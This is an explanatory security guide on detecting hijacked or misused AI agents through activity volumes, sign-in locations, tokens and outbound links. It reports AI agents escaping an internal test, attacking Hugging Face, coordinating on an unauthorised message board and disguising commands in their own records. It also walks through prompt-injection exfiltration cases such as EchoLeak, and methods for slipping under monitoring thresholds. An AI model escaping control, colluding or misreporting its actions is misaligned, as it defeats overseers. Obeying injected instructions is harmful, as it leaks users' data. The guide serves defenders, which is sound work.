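Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, and treats its speed as proof that it was working autonomously. Anthropic also noticed that the model took in far more data than it wrote out, which suggested that it was analysing stolen files rather than writing explanations for a human reader. A security team could also compare an agent's input with its output.

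People dispute how autonomous the campaign was, and Anthropic's own account contains evidence for both sides. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work. But people picked the targets and approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. The model sometimes claimed to have found credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic does not publish the logs an outsider would need to recalculate the 80–90% figure.

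Speed is weak evidence about whether the model, a person or a fixed script decided what to do next. A high request rate shows that nobody typed each command, but the group relied mostly on standard security tools such as network scanners and password crackers, and a scanner can send several requests per second without any AI.

The operators had got the model to cooperate by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences. Anthropic says the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. Claude Code can also make many requests in legitimate use, so it makes sense that a continuing pattern gave the group away rather than a brief burst of requests.

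### The Hugging Face intrusion, where it was not

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the agents were OpenAI models. They had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability, which OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards.

Hugging Face later reconstructed the attack. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. Over those almost 108 hours, the attack averaged only 2.7 actions a minute. Ruth's harmless agent is four times as fast during its monthly run, so a limit on average speed that allowed her agent's run would also have allowed this attack.

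The average does hide some variation. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay, puts the exact total at 17,613, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks it down by day:

| Day in July 2026 | Actions | Average per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 (from 02:28 UTC) | 3,779 | 2.9 |
| Friday 10 | 1,135 | 0.8 |
| Saturday 11 | 7,677 | 5.3 |
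| Sunday 12 | 3,892 | 2.7 |
| Monday 13 (to 14:14 UTC) | 1,130 | 1.3 |

Even on the Saturday, the average speed was half that of Ruth's agent. The day probably included much faster bursts, which a one-minute window might have caught.

The total includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, so the real number may be higher. The security company Anzenna points out that 4,914 of these actions took place on other organisations' systems before the agents had touched Hugging Face, so Hugging Face's defences could not have reacted to them. The remaining 12,699 actions average about 3.4 a minute, so the comparison with Ruth's agent hardly changes.

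The persistence of the attack was more unusual than its speed. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to Hugging Face, most of the actions failed. SC Media's commentary *Why human-speed defense has failed* argues that a capable person could have found the same flaws but could not have kept trying for days. This suggests counting failures as well as measuring speed. Almost all the calls Ruth's agent makes on a normal run succeed, so a session that continues through hundreds of refusals deserves attention at any speed. Working long hours is a weaker sign for an agent than for a person, since a company may want an agent to watch a mailbox all night.

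The agents were also sending data out at a modest pace. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents left tools, command output and stolen files. A catalogue of the repositories listed 544 objects uploaded over eight hours and 36 minutes, or about one a minute. Ruth's agent normally sends one email per run, so uploads at that pace would make its count of send actions look abnormal long before its overall rate of activity did.

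Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that software which uses a language model to sort alerts found the intrusion by connecting several signals. But according to noze's summary of the later technical report, several security tools had produced signals during the attack, and nobody had connected them or raised their priority in time. Much of the activity happened on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

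### A bulk export in very few requests

The theft of Salesforce data in August 2025 is closer to Ruth's situation, because the intruders used access that the victims had granted to software. Drift, a chatbot from Salesloft, connects to a customer's Salesforce database with a token. McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* reports that intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens. The tokens let them read the customers' data directly, and the chatbot itself did not malfunction.

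*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's threat intelligence report on the case, dates the exports from 8 August to at least 18 August. The intruder ran four short queries to count the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a database. The intruder also queried the details of twenty users and, separately, up to 10,000 support cases, then searched the stolen data for passwords and access keys that might open further systems. The campaign hit hundreds of Salesforce customers (SecurityWeek, *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign*, 2025).

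The six queries in the published examples could have extracted more than 10,000 records from the database. A monitor that counted requests would have recorded only six actions, fewer than Ruth makes in a quiet hour. Dilys therefore has to count the records each request returns. If a service logs only the requests, she cannot measure this kind of theft.

The four counting queries are a possible early sign. An integration that looks up one customer at a time should rarely need to count them all, although a reporting tool may do so every morning. The intruder deleted the query jobs afterwards, but this did not affect the logs, which Larsen and colleagues advise affected companies to search for the queries. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the first known theft.

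### Slow misuse and shared work

An attacker who stays below the threshold can avoid these alerts. Ruth's weekly job normally opens 580 files, and Dilys gets an alert at 788. A prompt injection that made the agent open 200 extra files each Friday would bring a typical run to 780, just under the limit. In a little over nine weeks, it would collect as many extra files as the single run of 2,400 did.

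Dilys can catch this with a cumulative sum, which adds up small excesses over time. Each week she adds the number of files above 620, the median plus one median absolute deviation, to a running total. If a run is below 620, she subtracts the difference, but the total never goes below zero. The nine past runs could not have taken the total above 60 in any order. Runs of 780 add 160 each, so an alert set at 400 would go off in the third week. By then the attacker would have taken 600 extra files. An attacker who took only forty extra files a week would still escape detection and would have about 2,000 after a year.

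Attackers can also split the work among several agents. If four agents each open 600 files, each scores 0.3, although together they have opened 2,400. The GTG-1002 attackers similarly gave Claude small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own.

In the Hugging Face attack, the work was split into much smaller shares. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three researchers into OpenAI to study the agents' actions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. If those 700 carried out all of the recovered actions, they averaged about 25 each, a fifth of the calls in one of Ruth's monthly runs. The agents divided the work among themselves.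 During the periods when it was active, one coordinator sent about 10% of the assignments on the board.

Dilys should count activity in several ways. A total for each agent shows when one agent is doing too much, and a total for each requester shows when several agents working under Ruth's name are doing too much together. If the agents work for different people, only a total for the folder or database they are all reading will show the problem. These totals will also rise when a department starts to use more agents for ordinary work, so they need their own baselines.

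She should take the counts from the services' logs where she can, rather than from the agent's own records. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had learned to make one command appear in their records as another. About 7% of the evaluated transcripts contained such substitutions, all small in scale.

### Busy periods and contaminated baselines

Harmless work also has peaks. If deliveries to the wholesaler double in the week before Christmas, the agent will open about 1,160 files and score almost 10. Dilys could compare that week with just the earlier Christmas weeks, but she would gain only one new figure a year. Even a monthly job would give her only twelve.

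Dividing the number of files by the amount of work is more practical. Suppose each delivery produces two files, a delivery note and an invoice. A normal week then has 290 deliveries and 580 files, and the Christmas week has 580 deliveries and 1,160 files, so the ratio is two in both weeks. If an outsider used the busy week to copy 400 more files, the ratio would rise to about 2.7. The number of deliveries has to come from a system that the agent cannot change, or the agent could make its own activity look normal.

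Baselines are least reliable when built during an attack, because the software learns the misuse as normal behaviour. OpenAI's incident shows how long that period can be. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the company learned in late May that some models it was testing were using a security flaw to get online. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and staff decided they did not need to stop the test. Any baseline for those agents' network traffic built from June data would have included unauthorised access.

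The robust score gives some protection, because one or two bad runs out of nine barely move the median. But if Dilys always uses the last nine runs, then after five weeks at around 2,400 files most of those runs are bad, so the median is also around 2,400 and the alerts stop.

Gradual growth can keep the score too low to trigger even the first alert. If an attacker makes the agent open 5% more files each week, then after nine weeks every new run scores only about 1.8 against the previous nine, however large the runs have become. In less than seven months the agent would be opening 2,400 files a week.

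Dilys can reduce this risk by leaving any run that raised an alert out of the baseline until somebody has explained it. She can also keep a fixed copy of the first baseline and compare each new run with both that copy and recent runs. The fixed copy is only useful if those first runs were clean, so before relying on it she should check them against the work Ruth requested, starting with the number of deliveries in each of those weeks.

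## Impossible travel and simultaneous sessions

The two unexplained ledger entries from Virginia are too few for a volume limit to catch, but Dilys can also check where requests come from. Security teams have long assumed that one person cannot be in London and Virginia within four minutes, and vendors call the check based on this "impossible travel". The assumption fails whenever an agent on a rented server works for somebody in another country.

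### From two addresses to a speed

The software takes two events under one account, such as two sign-ins, and looks up each egress address in a database that maps blocks of IP addresses to locations. It divides the shortest distance over the earth's surface between the two locations by the time between the events. If the resulting speed is higher than an airliner's, the software raises an alert.

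Suppose Ruth signs in from London at 09:00. At 09:04 her agent signs in to the ledger with her login from Virginia, about 5,900 km away:

```
implied speed = distance ÷ time = 5,900 km ÷ (4/60) h = 88,500 km/h
```

An airliner cruises at about 900 km/h. Okta, which sells sign-in services, compares each successful sign-in with the one before it and applies a default limit of 805 km/h to the travel speed between them, according to its *About behavior types*.

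At that limit, the two sign-ins raise an alert only if they are less than about seven hours and twenty minutes apart. If the agent started at 17:00 instead, and nobody had signed in as Ruth since 09:00, the implied speed would be about 738 km/h and the agent would not raise an alert. A thief in Virginia who waited until 17:00 to sign in would also avoid one.

The formula divides by zero when two events happen at the same moment, so Dilys can look for overlapping sessions instead. Two sessions overlap if each one starts before the other ends, so Ruth's session from 09:00 to 12:30 overlaps with the agent's from 09:04 to 09:15. This test also works over short distances. If a thief in Manchester, about 260 km away, signs in an hour after Ruth, the implied speed is only 260 km/h, but the two sessions overlap if Ruth is still working. But many people stay signed in on a laptop and a phone at once,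 so Dilys should look only at overlaps that involve an unfamiliar device or network.

### Where an agent's requests leave from

A cloud-hosted agent sends its requests from a data centre, so their IP address shows the server's location rather than the requester's. Ruth's agent can therefore trigger the check every month while working correctly.

An agent that runs entirely on Ruth's laptop normally uses the same network as her browser. Both then have the same egress address, so the impossible-travel check finds zero distance between them and never flags the agent, even if it is following a prompt injection.

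An app on the laptop may still send its requests from the cloud. Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP* covers connections between its Claude assistant and outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools. These connections start from Anthropic's servers even when the employee uses the desktop app. Anthropic's *What is MCP?* says the company does not forward the user's address to the outside service, so the service has no London address to compare. A local MCP server, which is a program on the laptop itself, uses the laptop's own network. Because one app can have both kinds of connection, Dilys's list of agents should give the exit point of each.

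### Telling a working agent from a stolen token

The table lists four questions that help separate harmless cases from dangerous ones. The first two are about the session from the unexpected place.

| Do the records mark it as the agent's? | Does its address belong to the agent's provider? | Does one token appear on two networks? | Do both sessions behave like a person? | Most likely explanation |
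|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | No | The agent is working normally from the cloud |
| Yes | No | No | No | The provider is using new addresses, or somebody else has the agent's login |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Somebody has copied the agent's token |
| No | Yes | No | No | Ruth has an undeclared agent, or somebody else's agent has her password |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | Somebody has copied Ruth's token, or her device has changed networks |
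| No | No | No | Yes | Somebody has Ruth's password, or she is also using a phone or a VPN |

Dilys answers the first question by using the agent's name in the log or, for the ledger, by finding a match in the agent's own record. The third question requires the company's sign-in service to log every address that presents a given token. The service should log a fingerprint of the token instead of the token itself, because anyone who could read the token could use it.

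The pace of a session often answers the fourth question. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested further evidence, including how a program sets up its encrypted connection and which headers it sends. They recorded six web agents, three conventional crawlers and human users on their own website. A simple classifier identified all of them correctly from full sessions. After three requests, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrong identifications, was just over 60%. Dilys should therefore wait for more than a few requests before judging a session, and expect worse results than in a controlled test with known agents.

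In the invented case, the agent's record accounts for the sign-in from Virginia, and the address belongs to the agent's provider. The sign-in service gave Ruth and the agent separate tokens, and each token has stayed on one network. The Virginia session makes a call about every five seconds, while activity in the London session matches Ruth's usual pace. The alert is therefore harmless, and the eighty ledger entries that match the agent's record are cleared too. Two other entries from Virginia don't match the record, so they remain under suspicion.

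The case would be different if the agent's token for the document store also arrived at 09:06 from a hosting company in Amsterdam. The log would still name both Ruth and the agent, but the agent runs only in Virginia, and its record would contain no such call. The likely explanation would be token replay, in which somebody uses a copy of a valid token, as the intruders did with the Salesloft Drift tokens. The implied travel speed would not distinguish this from the harmless case, because it is far above an airliner's in both.

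### What identity products detect and exclude

Microsoft's *Create Defender for Cloud Apps anomaly detection policies* describes an impossible-travel check that compares activities within one session or across several. It has many exclusions:

- It ignores VPNs and places that other people in the organisation use regularly.
- It compares countries or regions, so two sessions in the same country, or in neighbouring ones, never raise an alert.
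- It ignores a pair of addresses if the company has marked both as safe, unless an administrator has set the sensitivity to high. If only one is safe, the check runs as usual.
- It does not cover failed logins or non-interactive ones, in which a program signs in for a user who types nothing.

The last exclusion matters for agents, which often renew their access without the requester doing anything.

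Microsoft also leaves out addresses that do not represent a physical place, such as those of VPN services and cloud providers, according to a post on its security blog, *Detecting and Remediating Impossible Travel* (assafyatziv, 2022). The post credits this and other changes with cutting false positives by almost 75%, but does not give the number of real attacks they hid. Microsoft's check may therefore raise no alert about Ruth's agent or about a thief who rents a cloud server.

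Two other detections in Microsoft's sign-in service, Entra, are better suited to catching a stolen agent token because they do not need sign-ins from two distant places. The unfamiliar sign-in properties detection compares the network, device, browser and location with the user's history. It covers non-interactive sign-ins, where Microsoft advises extra scrutiny because of the risk of token replay. The anomalous token detection flags tokens with unusual traits, such as an odd lifetime or use from an unfamiliar place. Microsoft warns that this second detection's low- and medium-risk alerts are more likely than usual to be false alarms.

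Entra's travel detections also arrive late. Entra calculates them after the sign-in, and Microsoft says such results can take up to 48 hours to reach the reports. Ruth's agent finishes in eleven minutes, so it may be done before they appear. The check for unfamiliar properties runs during the sign-in, and its details appear within five to ten minutes.

Entra has separate detections for agents that use its own agent identities. Microsoft lists six, and none checks for impossible travel. One flags failed attempts to reach forbidden resources, which may mean somebody is replaying the agent's token. Another flags an agent that signs in for a user Entra has already rated as risky, so a false travel alert about Ruth could make her agent look suspicious too.

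Vendors disagree about how serious impossible travel is. JumpCloud, which sells identity management, rates it "almost always Critical" even on its own, because it has so few legitimate explanations. That rating was more reasonable when only people signed in. Palo Alto Networks' *Impossible travel by a cloud identity* describes a rule with the lowest rating, "Informational". This suits agents better, though an analyst with a long queue may never open such an alert. The rule also suppresses repeated alerts for five days, so a harmless alert on Monday might hide a real one on Wednesday.

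Oort, another identity-security product, excludes events if it has seen both devices before. That could stop alarms about Ruth's agent after its first run, if the agent keeps using the same server. A thief's new machine would still count as unfamiliar.

### When the location is wrong

The check produced false alarms long before agents existed. A virtual private network (VPN) sends traffic through a server elsewhere, so an employee in Leeds may appear to be in Frankfurt. Some VPNs carry only part of the traffic. In assafyatziv's example, a laptop at home reaches Microsoft 365 directly but reaches the code-hosting service GitHub through a VPN in another country. An agent on Ruth's laptop could then appear to be in two countries at once, even though it normally shares her address.

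Phones cause similar errors. A phone can switch from home Wi-Fi to the mobile network within seconds. When its owner travels, the mobile network may route its traffic through the home country while the hotel's Wi-Fi shows the real location. Microsoft's *How to investigate anomaly detection alerts* describes a phone in airplane mode that remains connected to company email during a trip and sets off the alert when it reconnects at the destination.

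Cloud services can add their own IP addresses to a user's activity. *Microsoft Defender Impossible Travel Activity* (Mora, 2026), a post on a Microsoft support forum, reports alerts between the United States and Mexico when users opened a file in SharePoint and then in OneDrive. The Mexican addresses belonged to Microsoft. This is one customer's account, but it is easy to check by looking up who owns each address.

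The location database can also be out of date. Okta's *About Behavior Detection* says that Okta gets its location data from another company and updates it weekly, so a block of IP addresses that moves could have the wrong location for days. Location errors near borders add to the false alarms. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Demystifying Impossible Traveler Detection*, a simple search for users in two countries within an hour can produce hundreds or thousands of alerts a day.

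Before treating an alert as theft, Dilys should look up who owns both addresses and ask Ruth whether she has travelled. If one address belongs to an approved VPN, Dilys can add that VPN's range to the software's list.

### Published address ranges

Some agent providers publish the IP addresses their requests come from, which lets Dilys answer the second question in the table. Anthropic's *IP addresses* lists two outbound ranges, which together contain 6,144 IPv4 addresses. It also lists five retired addresses that customers should remove from their firewall rules. If a company keeps a retired address on its safe list and someone else later acquires it, the exemption will apply to the new holder's traffic.

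OpenAI publishes its address ranges too, but the list has been out of date at times. On OpenAI's developer forum, msandersfresha (2026) reported that seven addresses connecting to a chat app were missing from the list, which had last been updated on 24 June. OpenAI updated it on 8 July. Someone who was apparently on OpenAI's staff later replied that the ranges were "best effort" and strongly recommended mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection prove their identity with certificates. An address outside the published ranges is therefore worth investigating but doesn't prove theft.

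A match also proves little. OpenAI's *IP egress ranges* says that a published range identifies OpenAI's network, not a particular user or workspace. Anthropic's *Network requirements*, written for its Claude Tag product, says that customers share one range and cannot have their own addresses. An intruder who connected Ruth's stolen login to their own account with the same provider could therefore arrive from the same addresses as her agent.

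The risk is much greater if Dilys exempts a whole cloud provider to stop the monthly alarm. Anyone can rent a server from a large cloud company within minutes, and Arcjet, which sells protection for websites, says attackers tend to use hosting addresses for this reason. A thief with Ruth's password and a server in the exempted cloud would never set off the check. If Dilys also marked the London office as safe, Microsoft's software would by default ignore every pair of sessions between the office and that cloud.

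If the wholesaler pays for a fixed address for its own server in Virginia, Dilys can set a safer, narrower exemption that covers only sign-ins that come from that address and match the agent's record.

### Cryptographically signed requests

A signature is better evidence than an IP address, because renting a server nearby does not give a thief the signing key. Meunier and Major (2026) propose a common method in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. The agent's provider keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address. The agent's software signs parts of each request with the private key and includes the web address. The receiving server fetches the public key to check the signature.

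A valid signature proves that somebody with the provider's key signed those parts of the message. Meunier and Major stress that it doesn't show whether the agent is harmless, whether it has permission, or whom it works for, so Dilys still needs the token to link a request to Ruth. The signature and the token work best together, because a thief who has only the token can't sign. If the agent always signs its requests, an unsigned request with its token is a strong sign of theft.

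An eavesdropper could also copy a signed request and send it again. If the signature covers only the website's name, it works for any page and any action on that site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. Providers can be stricter. In August 2025, software developer Simon Willison captured a request from ChatGPT's agent that was valid for one hour, and its signature also covered the action and the page.

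In September 2026, the method was still a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, but companies were already using it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* reports that the cloud browser signs its requests and that the web-infrastructure companies Akamai and Cloudflare, among others, verify the signatures automatically. At launch, the browser could not sign in to websites, so its signatures helped sites recognize an anonymous visitor. Dilys needs to identify an agent inside an employee's account.

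### Tokens bound to one device

The first two measures help Dilys recognize the agent, whereas device binding makes a stolen token useless on other devices. The device creates a private key and stores it in protected hardware, where malware cannot easily copy it. The service accepts the token only with proof that the device still holds the key. If a thief copies the token to Amsterdam, the service rejects it because that proof is missing.

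Google does this for session cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in to a website. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) announced the feature for Chrome on Windows in April 2026, with macOS to follow. Chrome must regularly prove that it holds the key before the website will issue a new short-lived cookie, so a stolen cookie may still work for a short time. On 28 May, Google turned the feature on by default for users of its Workspace office software, according to *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Other websites have to add support themselves, according to VPNCentral's *Google starts rolling out device-bound Chrome sessions*.

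Microsoft's version protects the tokens that applications use to request access through Entra. In August 2026, Microsoft's *Token Protection* (2026) listed support for installed Windows applications that connect to five services, including Exchange Online, SharePoint Online and Teams. Microsoft's *Token Protection Deployment Guide* (2026) described support for Apple devices as still in preview and excluding browser-based applications. Microsoft also describes a preview for web applications, limited to the service that manages Azure cloud resources. Device binding therefore covers common office software but is far from universal, and Ruth's old ledger is unlikely to support it.

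Binding also affects legitimate agents. An agent in Virginia cannot use a token that works only on Ruth's laptop, so the company has to give it its own token, ideally through delegated access. An agent on the laptop can use Ruth's bound token. If a prompt injection takes control of that agent, every request will come from the expected address with a valid proof.

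## Unfamiliar outbound links and images

Even if a hijacked agent passes every location check, the attacker gains nothing until the data leaves the company. One simple way to get it out is to put it in a web address and have a program request that address. Dilys can look for this by checking which sites receive requests after an agent runs and what the addresses contain.

### How a web address carries data

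A browser sends a site the full address of each page it opens, and websites commonly log these addresses. An address can end in extra text, such as a search term or an order number. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an attacker can trick a model into requesting an address that ends in private data. The attacker, who runs the site at that address, can then read the data in its log, even if the site returns only an error.

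In a typical attack, a prompt injection makes the agent pick out private text, add it to the attacker's web address and write the result into its answer as a link. The data leaves the company only when a program requests that address, for example because the employee clicks the link.

An attacker can use an image to steal data without the employee clicking anything. Many assistants write their answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation that uses punctuation marks to add formatting, links and images. The app that displays the answer usually fetches any image from the address given. Willison calls this kind of theft Markdown exfiltration. The employee may see only a broken-image icon.

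Chat apps can also request an address without a click, because many of them fetch each link in a message to show a preview of the page. Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* describes this for Slack. A preview makes the same kind of network request as a click, according to the security company PromptArmor, so an agent that posts a link in a channel can leak data as soon as its message appears. An agent with a web-browsing tool can open the address itself.

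*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions for such thefts: access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to send data out. Ruth's agent meets all three because it reads the purchase ledger, opens files that suppliers wrote, and writes emails and reports that other people's software displays.

### How much one address can hold

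An address cannot contain every character, so software usually encodes data before adding it. Base64, a common encoding, uses 64 different characters. Since 64 is 2 to the power of 6, each character carries 6 bits. The capacity of a 2,000-character address, and the number of addresses needed for a 100 KB file, are therefore:

```
2,000 characters × 6 bits = 12,000 bits = 1,500 bytes
100 KB = 100 × 1,024 bytes = 102,400 bytes
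102,400 ÷ 1,500 = 68.3, so 69 requests
```

A 100 KB file holds about 17,000 words of plain text. Many systems accept web addresses longer than 2,000 characters, so an attacker might need fewer requests.

In a network log, this theft would appear as 69 requests to one domain, probably within a minute or two, each with a unique address close to 2,000 characters long. Someone reading a website normally receives far more data than they send, but here the addresses alone total about 138,000 characters. If the site answers each request with a 43-byte, one-pixel image, the replies total only about 3 KB.

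A small theft is much harder to see. If each supplier's name and bank details take 35 bytes, the details of all forty suppliers take 1,400 bytes and fit in a single web address. A six-digit security code takes only six characters.

The address can also contain a download link to a file. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork agent, which could email its own user without approval. Those emails could contain external images whose addresses included download links that worked without a login. One short request could therefore give an attacker a file of any size.

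### EchoLeak, from the email to the image request

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers at Aim Security built a working attack and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. One of the company's founders told Fortune (2025) that they had spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the sequence of the attack from public reports but does not reproduce the attack.

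The attacker first emails an employee. The message has no malicious attachment and reads like ordinary business correspondence, but some of the text is meant as instructions for Copilot. The employee does not have to open the message for the attack to work.

Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches the employee's emails and files for relevant material and adds what it finds to the model's input, which now contains both the attacker's email and internal documents. The model follows the instructions in the email and writes an answer containing an image whose address includes sensitive details.

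When the employee's app displays the answer, it requests the image through a Microsoft Teams service. The service fetches the attacker's address, and the details arrive in the attacker's log. The employee sees what looks like a broken image.

Three Microsoft defences failed: a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter to remove external links from answers, and a browser rule that allowed images only from approved domains. The failure of the browser rule matters most for detection. The employee's app contacted only an approved Microsoft domain, so a search of the company's network log for unfamiliar domains would have found nothing.

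EchoLeak is CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. GCVE (2025), a database that republishes the catalogue, lists severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 ("critical") from Microsoft and 7.5 ("high") from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft's score is higher because the company assumed that an attack could reach beyond the vulnerable component and change some data.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers did not need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The finders' report, on the website of Cato Networks (2025), says that they knew of no affected customers and that, to the best of their knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. The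 lack of known victims is reassuring but not conclusive, because a customer who lost data this way would have had little reason to notice.

### Other routes out

Since EchoLeak, researchers have found similar flaws in many products. The differences between these flaws matter to Dilys because they determine which log, if any, would show the theft.

Attackers could exploit SearchLeak, another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, if an employee clicked one link. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a link to a real Microsoft page with instructions for Copilot in its address. When the employee clicked it, Copilot searched the mailbox and put what it found into an image address. Microsoft's output filter acted too late to stop the request for the image, which went to Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Bing then fetched the attacker's address. Ordinary link filters were unlikely to flag the link because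 it led to a real Microsoft domain, according to The Next Web. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it, but scored it at only 6.5 out of 10, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).

In 2025, Noma Security found ForcedLeak, a vulnerability in Salesforce's Agentforce. An attacker could write instructions into a web form for potential customers, and the agent would read them when an employee asked about that entry. Willison explains that Salesforce restricted images to approved domains, but one of those domains had expired. The researchers registered it and received the data. Salesforce corrected the list and added a control on the links its agents can produce.

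The email app Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, and a form can store text passed in its URL. An attacker could therefore collect the contents of emails in their own form. Checking the domain's age or reputation would not have flagged this, because Google still owned the domain.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that can read a user's mailbox and browse the web. A hostile email made the agent open the attacker's web address with its own browsing tool, which runs on OpenAI's servers, so the employee's device made no suspicious request. Radware says the final version of the attack worked every time in repeated tests, but does not give the number of tests. Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August.

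The researchers who found EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, published three more Copilot flaws on 3 December 2026 under the name ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that all three started with an email and required no click. In one, Bing fetched an image address. In another, Copilot created a document containing an address, which Microsoft's background systems then fetched. In the third, Copilot ran code that sent data directly to an outside server, although the environment it ran in was supposed to have no outside connection. Microsoft fixed the flaws between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knew of no affected customers.

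The table compares what the company's own network could have recorded if an employee had been working in the office.

| Case | What starts the theft | What contacts the attacker's site or storage | What the office network could record |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An email | A Microsoft Teams service | A request to a Microsoft domain |
| SearchLeak | One click on a Microsoft link | Bing | A request to Bing |
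| ForcedLeak | An entry in a web form | The employee's browser | A request to a domain on Salesforce's approved list |
| Superhuman | An email | The employee's email app | A request to a Google domain |
| ShadowLeak | An email | OpenAI's servers | No request to the attacker |
| ReLeak, by document | An email | Microsoft's background systems | No request to the attacker |

Fixing one flaw has not prevented others. Radware found a successor to ShadowLeak, and OpenAI fixed this second flaw in December 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Varonis found another Copilot leak two months after SearchLeak. *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a flaw in Atlassian's assistant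 Rovo that a single crafted link could exploit, which Atlassian has fixed. These are researchers' demonstrations, so they show that such thefts are possible in widely used products but not how often criminals carry them out.

### Five checks and the logs they need

Dilys's two main sources for these checks are the log of the office's web proxy, a server that all web traffic from the office passes through, and the agent's own record, which includes the text of its answers and emails. Most websites use encryption, which hides everything in an address after the domain name. Unless the company decrypts its staff's web traffic at the proxy, the log for most sites contains only the domain, the time and the amount of data.

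| Check | Where to look | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A domain that is new to the company or newly registered | Proxy log or domain-lookup log, plus public registration records | Theft through a familiar domain |
| A long or random-looking address | Decrypted proxy log, or the agent's answers and tool calls | Short secrets |
| A burst of image requests to one domain | Proxy log | A theft that needs only one request |
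| A request soon after the agent read outside content | The agent's record, matched by time with the proxy log | A request made hours later |
| A trusted domain that relays to another site | Decrypted proxy log, or the agent's answers and tool calls | Relays that hide the final address |

For the first check, Dilys compares each domain with those that anyone at the company has contacted in the past ninety days. She can then look up its registration date. The two tests can give different answers. In ForcedLeak, computers on a customer's network might have contacted the Salesforce domain many times before it expired, in which case it would not have counted as new. But its registration date would normally have been recent, because the researchers had just re-registered it.

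Length is easy to measure, but random-looking text needs a formula. A common choice is Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a piece of text uses its different characters:

```
entropy per character = −Σ p × log2(p)
```

Here p is one character's share of the text, and the sum covers every different character. Ordinary English scores about 4 bits. A long piece of Base64 usually scores above 5, and its maximum is 6. A limit of 5 would catch much Base64 data, but an attacker could avoid it by using an encoding with only 16 different characters, which never scores above 4. The limit would also miss short secrets. A six-digit code with no repeated digits scores about 2.6, the maximum for six characters.

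Reddy and Gujral recommend checks on length and randomness, along with lists of approved domains. They did not test any of these measures, so they report no detection or false-alarm rates. Dilys would have to set her limits from her own company's traffic.

The burst check uses the same sliding window as the volume checks. A normal web page can load dozens of images within seconds, so the total number of image requests is not very useful. Counting the different addresses requested at one unfamiliar domain works better, especially when every reply is tiny. This can also catch thefts that use only short addresses. In July 2026, Willison described how a hostile site had got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer through the order in which it visited a series of short addresses, which did not need to look random. Anthropic has since closed the gap.

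Dilys does the timing check by noting when the agent opens anything written by an outsider, then looking for new outbound requests in the next few minutes. This suits an agent that mostly reads internal files, but every statement Ruth's agent opens comes from a supplier, so almost any request in her monthly job would fall inside the window. The check also misses delayed requests. In one of the ReLeak attacks, Microsoft's systems could fetch the address after the conversation had ended, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*.

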